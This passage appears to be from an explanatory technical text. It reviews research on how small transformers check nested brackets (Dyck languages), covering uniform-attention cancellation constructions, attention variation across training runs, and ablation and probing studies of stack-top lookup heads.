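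Wen and colleagues prove an approximate version for strings of length N, in which the vector left by a pair can be at most of order 1/N relative to the rest of the sum. The theorem assumes an extremely small loss, because the loss is an average and the network must handle even the rarest prefix correctly. With two bracket types, equal chances of opening and closing, and N = 40, the loss must be below about 10^(−48). No training run gets near that, so the theorem supports the intuition but doesn't strictly apply to real networks.

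### Recovering the stack top from an average

The balance condition also allows a network with no selective attention. Wen and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that generates Dyck-(k,D) strings of any length using uniform attention in both layers. It has a start token and a future mask but no positional encoding.

The first layer computes the depth, much as in the two-layer construction. In the second layer, the value vector has one entry for each combination of bracket type and level. An open bracket puts +1 in its entry, and its matching close bracket puts −1 in the same entry. At position 6 of the running example `([]{()})`, the average has the following parts.

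| Position | Symbol | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 1/7 | 0 |
| 1 | `(` | 1/7 | +1 for round, level 1 |
| 2 | `[` | 1/7 | +1 for square, level 2 |
| 3 | `]` | 1/7 | −1 for square, level 2 |
| 4 | `{` | 1/7 | +1 for curly, level 2 |
| 5 | `(` | 1/7 | +1 for round, level 3 |
| 6 | `)` | 1/7 | −1 for round, level 3 |

The square brackets cancel, as do the round brackets at level 3. This leaves 1/7 for round at level 1 and 1/7 for curly at level 2, which is the whole stack. Normalising the vector to length 1 turns both entries into 0.71. The depth at position 6 is 2, so the feed-forward network reads the entries for level 2 and identifies the stack top as curly.

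Another thousand matched pairs would shrink both entries to 1/2007, but normalisation would again turn them into 0.71. With d brackets open, each entry is 1/√d after normalisation, however long the string is.

This network keeps the same tallies as the counting program from the previous section and needs similar width. It never looks up the stack top, and its attention map is identical for all strings of the same length. The computation happens in the values and in a feed-forward network with six layers instead of the usual two.

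The result depends on normalising the attention output before adding the residual connection, as Wen and colleagues do. The GPT-style networks in their comparison add the residual first. This combines the shrinking entries with the bracket's own vector, which doesn't shrink, so normalisation no longer scales them back up. The balance condition is then still necessary but no longer sufficient for arbitrary lengths. Such a network could still use cancellation over a limited range of lengths.

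The theorem also leaves out the depth-matching head. Because the first layer passes on no positions, the second layer has no information about which of two brackets came later. The strings `([]{()` and `({}[()` both contain a `[` and a `{` at depth 2, but the stack top is `{` in the first and `[` in the second. The final `)` gives `[` the same score in both strings, and likewise `{`, so no head of this kind can select the stack top in both. Cancellation still works because the first string contains a `]` and the second a `}`. A network with access to positions can use a tie-break term instead and doesn't have to satisfy the balance condition.

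### Forty runs with different attention

Wen and colleagues also trained networks on Dyck-(2,4), because a construction with uniform attention does not show what training produces. The networks had two layers, one head per layer and 50 numbers per position, and the training strings had fewer than 28 symbols. All the networks predicted close brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most did not have stack-like attention in the second layer.

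To measure how much attention differed between runs, they trained each design from 40 random starting points and compared the attention maps on the string `[[[[]]]](((())))`. The attention variation is the sum of squared differences between two maps, averaged over pairs of runs.

| Design | Attention variation |
|---|---|
| Standard, position encoded as a scalar | 2.20 |
| Standard, no positional encoding | 2.27 |
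| First layer fixed to give type and depth | 0.24 |
| Random attention maps | 2.85 |

The variation for the standard designs is much closer to that of the random maps than to zero. It would be close to zero if every run had learned to attend sharply to the stack top.

The variation can exceed the random figure, though, because random maps spread their weight thinly over many positions and so never differ much from each other. Two heads that attend sharply to different positions differ by 2 in one row of the map. A variation of 2.2 could therefore come from a complete difference in one row or from small differences throughout the map. On unfinished strings, the variation between standard networks rose to 11.92 with positions and 14.51 without, far above any random baseline. Some of those networks attended mostly to the current symbol and others to the beginning of the string.

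Variation is low with a fixed first layer partly because there is less left to learn. For the reason given above, these networks could not have learned to select the latest bracket, so the absence of stack-like attention in them is expected. The standard designs provide stronger evidence.

In a further set of runs, variation was measured separately for each layer. For two-layer networks on several bracket languages, it was between 0.05 and 0.18 in the first layer and between 7 and 9.3 in the second, compared with 3.33 for random maps. In three-layer networks, it reached 24 to 26 in the third layer, about two thirds of the maximum for strings of that length. The first-layer attention of these three-layer networks was close to uniform, as counting depth requires, so the first stage of the two-layer construction may be much more common in trained networks than the second.

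Wen and colleagues then used the balance condition to improve training. They added a penalty that applies when putting a block of nested pairs before the string changes the network's predictions, which it should not do. The penalty reduced the imbalance and raised accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length. Without the penalty, less balanced networks generalised worse on complete strings, but this correlation disappeared on unfinished ones.

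### What a single attention map can establish

These results show that one cannot read a network's algorithm off a single attention map. A network can check brackets perfectly with uniform attention, and a neat attention pattern can be irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained four-layer networks to copy bracket strings and found heads that attended only to close brackets. This pattern does not help with copying, since the residual connections can carry each symbol to the output without any attention.

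Another of their theorems extends the warning to weight matrices. Given two transformers that behave differently and a much larger network with random weights, one can very probably delete weights from the large network to closely approximate either transformer, with any one chosen matrix identical in both versions. One therefore can't tell from that matrix which of the two the network approximates.

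The results do not rule out a depth-matching head in a particular network. Wen and colleagues say that interpretable patterns can emerge, though perhaps infrequently, and that their findings do not contradict studies that trace a whole circuit through a specific model. Ebrahimi and colleagues' observation also remains valid. But a picture of the attention is not enough to show how a head chooses its target or whether the network uses the result.

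### A trained network that seems to compare depths

Friedman and colleagues examined the queries and keys that produce the attention map. They trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings from Dyck-(20,10), with one head per layer, 32 numbers per position and a learned vector for each position. They tested the transformers on close brackets at least 10 positions from their matching open brackets. Accuracy was near-perfect on new patterns of opening and closing, and about 75% on strings nested more deeply than those in training.

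The first layer attends broadly, with extra weight on the start token. Its values for open and close brackets lie on opposite sides, as counting requires, but they also contain the bracket's type and position, which counting doesn't need. The second layer gives most of its weight to the top of the stack.

In the second layer, the queries and keys for each depth point in their own direction, as in the hand-built network. These vectors are longer for later positions, so among open brackets at the right depth, the latest one gets the highest score. The hand-built score adds position as a separate term, but here position multiplies the comparison of depths, which is riskier. If the directions for two depths have a cosine of 0.95, a bracket at the wrong depth can win by having a key about 5% longer.

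Another component of the queries and keys alternates in sign between odd and even depths. It lowers the score of every bracket whose depth is off by one, so the head is most likely to confuse the correct depth with one two levels away. This is consistent with the network's errors. When it predicts the wrong bracket at moderate depths, the head usually attends to a depth two higher or lower than the correct one.

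Friedman and colleagues tested this description by replacing the queries and keys with simplified versions and comparing the predictions. Keeping only the four most important dimensions left almost all predictions unchanged on familiar bracket patterns, so a few dimensions that encode depth and position are enough for the head to work there. On unfamiliar patterns, the simplified network made many errors that the original did not. Even with eight dimensions, it did worse than the original at depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training range. The original network evidently stores depth more finely than the simple description implies.

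Replacing softmax with hard attention left predictions nearly the same except on deeper strings, where accuracy improved slightly. Part of the gain came from cases where the head already scored the correct bracket highest but softmax gave too much weight to other brackets. A hand-built head fails in the same way if its attention scale is too small.

This is the closest match to a depth-matching head in these studies. However, the evidence rests partly on resemblance, because Friedman and colleagues used the hand-built algorithm as a guide and did not test whether changing the depth the network computes would shift attention accordingly.

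They also trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java code. Simplifying the heads did no extra harm on functions nested more deeply than those in training, although it did in the bracket languages. They suggest that in human-written code, the surrounding text often indicates the type of bracket. A model of code may therefore have less need for an exact lookup, so good predictions of close brackets in code are weak evidence that the model performs one.

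### Blocking the attention to the stack top

In 2026, Sharma and colleagues tested whether trained networks rely on their attention to the stack top. They used two-layer transformers with one head per layer, up to 64 numbers per position and learned position vectors. At close brackets, the second-layer head put at least 98% of its attention weight on the stack top. In the main network, this pattern was strong after 5,000 of 500,000 training steps.

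They then blocked attention to that position, so softmax shared its weight among the others. Blocking a random position instead lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. The last two columns below compare the accuracy after blocking the stack top with the chance of guessing the type.

| Language | Accuracy before | Drop, in percentage points | Accuracy after | Chance of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
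| Dyck-(20,18) | 99.99% | 95.4 | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck-(30,14) | 99.81% | 96.5 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck-(40,10) | 99.93% | 97.7 | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck-(40,18) | 99.86% | 97.2 | 2.7% | 2.5% |

Under blocking, the networks do about as well as guessing, which implies that they have no other route to the bracket type. Blocking alone doesn't rule out cancellation, because a network that cancels matched pairs also gets the type from the stack top, the only bracket at its level that nothing cancels. But about 98% of the attention weight is on the stack top, which leaves little for matched pairs and suggests a lookup. Recency doesn't explain the result either, because the test covers only partners at least 10 positions apart. The later bracket can match the earlier one only if every bracket between them has been closed.

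A second experiment changed the type of an open bracket and then restored parts of the original computation at the position of the matching close bracket. Restoring the values from before the second layer's attention had no effect, while restoring those from just after it recovered every correct prediction. Sharma and colleagues note that the second result is guaranteed, since all later computation depends only on the restored values. Only the first result is informative, and it shows that information about the type had not reached the close bracket's position by the end of the first layer.

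The head therefore finds the top of the stack, and the network needs this head. It is less clear whether the head uses depth to do so. Sharma and colleagues fitted linear probes, which predict a quantity from a network's internal vectors, and partly recovered bracket depth (correlation 0.67). Removing the depth direction had almost no effect on accuracy, and they conclude that the network encodes depth without using it for prediction.

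That conclusion isn't evidence against depth matching. The probes were fitted to the output of the final block, which comes after the second layer's attention. By then the hand-built network has already fetched the type code, so it no longer needs the depth to choose the type of a close bracket. It needs the depth only to decide whether another open bracket may follow, which the accuracy measure ignores. The same test on the hand-built network should therefore also show that depth is present but unnecessary.

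A more relevant test removed probe directions from the queries and keys of the second layer. Removing 8 dimensions lowered the weight on the stack top by 0.78, and removing 32 lowered it by 0.89. This suggests that the head uses some of the information that the probes detect. But the depth probe yields only one direction, so the larger sets probably come from another probe for the distance between brackets in the tree of nested pairs. The test also needs a comparison with random directions, which Sharma and colleagues do not report, because removing 8 random dimensions elsewhere in the network lowered accuracy by 49 percentage points on average.

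One training run reached similar accuracy with its specialised attention in the first layer instead of the second. First-layer attention scores can depend only on the symbols and their positions, since no earlier layer has computed a depth, so this network does not use the depth lookup of the two-layer construction. Sharma and colleagues do not determine how it works.

They found a similar division of labour when a network had to match a verb to its subject in simple English sentences with other nouns in between. In three of four runs, blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. Each sentence has only one subject to find, however, so the task requires a lookup but not a stack.

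### Why the studies disagree

Network width may be one reason the results differ. Cancellation, as Wen and colleagues build it, needs an entry for every combination of type and level, which can be far more entries than the lookup needs.

| Study | Language | Numbers per position | Entries needed for cancellation | Second-layer attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | Dyck-2, up to 50 symbols | 256 | 50 | on the stack top only with a start token |
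| Wen and colleagues | Dyck-(2,4) | 50 | 8 | differs between runs |
| Friedman and colleagues | Dyck-(20,10) | 32 | 200 | on the stack top |
| Sharma and colleagues | Dyck-(20,10) to Dyck-(40,18) | 64 | 200 to 720 | on the stack top |

In the first two studies, both methods fit, and training produced stack-like attention in some cases but not others. In the last two, cancellation in this form does not fit, and the head attended to the stack top. A more compact version of cancellation could store a binary code for each level instead of one entry per type, but it would still need 18 × 6 = 108 numbers for Dyck-(40,18). The argument isn't conclusive, because a number can hold more than one bit and the studies also differ in string length, training data and architecture. One test would be to train networks of several widths on the same language and measure how much attention the stack top gets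 in each.

### A "Dyck head" in a larger language model

*SMELT* (2026) reports a "Dyck head" in language models trained on ordinary text and code. These looped models run their middle layers twice, and the study examines what the second pass adds. Its bracket task gives the model a few worked examples, each with an unfinished string and its completion, followed by a new string to complete. Without examples, the models scored close to 0%. With 32 examples, the looped model scored 29.8% and a comparable model without the second pass scored 26.4%.

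To find the head, the researchers disabled each head in the repeated layers in turn and chose the one whose removal most worsened the model's predictions on bracket prompts. This test identifies a head that matters for the task but doesn't show what the head does. In the largest model, they followed the head's attention at three points in a prompt with four examples.

| Target of attention | First pass | Second pass |
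|---|---|---|
| Beginning of the text | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Answers in the worked examples | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| Everything else | 0.16 | 0.13 |

On the second pass, the head mostly retrieves brackets from the answers to earlier examples, where the correct symbol already appears. It is neither matching depth nor favoring the latest open bracket. A head that looked up the top of the stack would attend to an open bracket in the string the model is completing, but at most 13% of this head's attention weight can go there.
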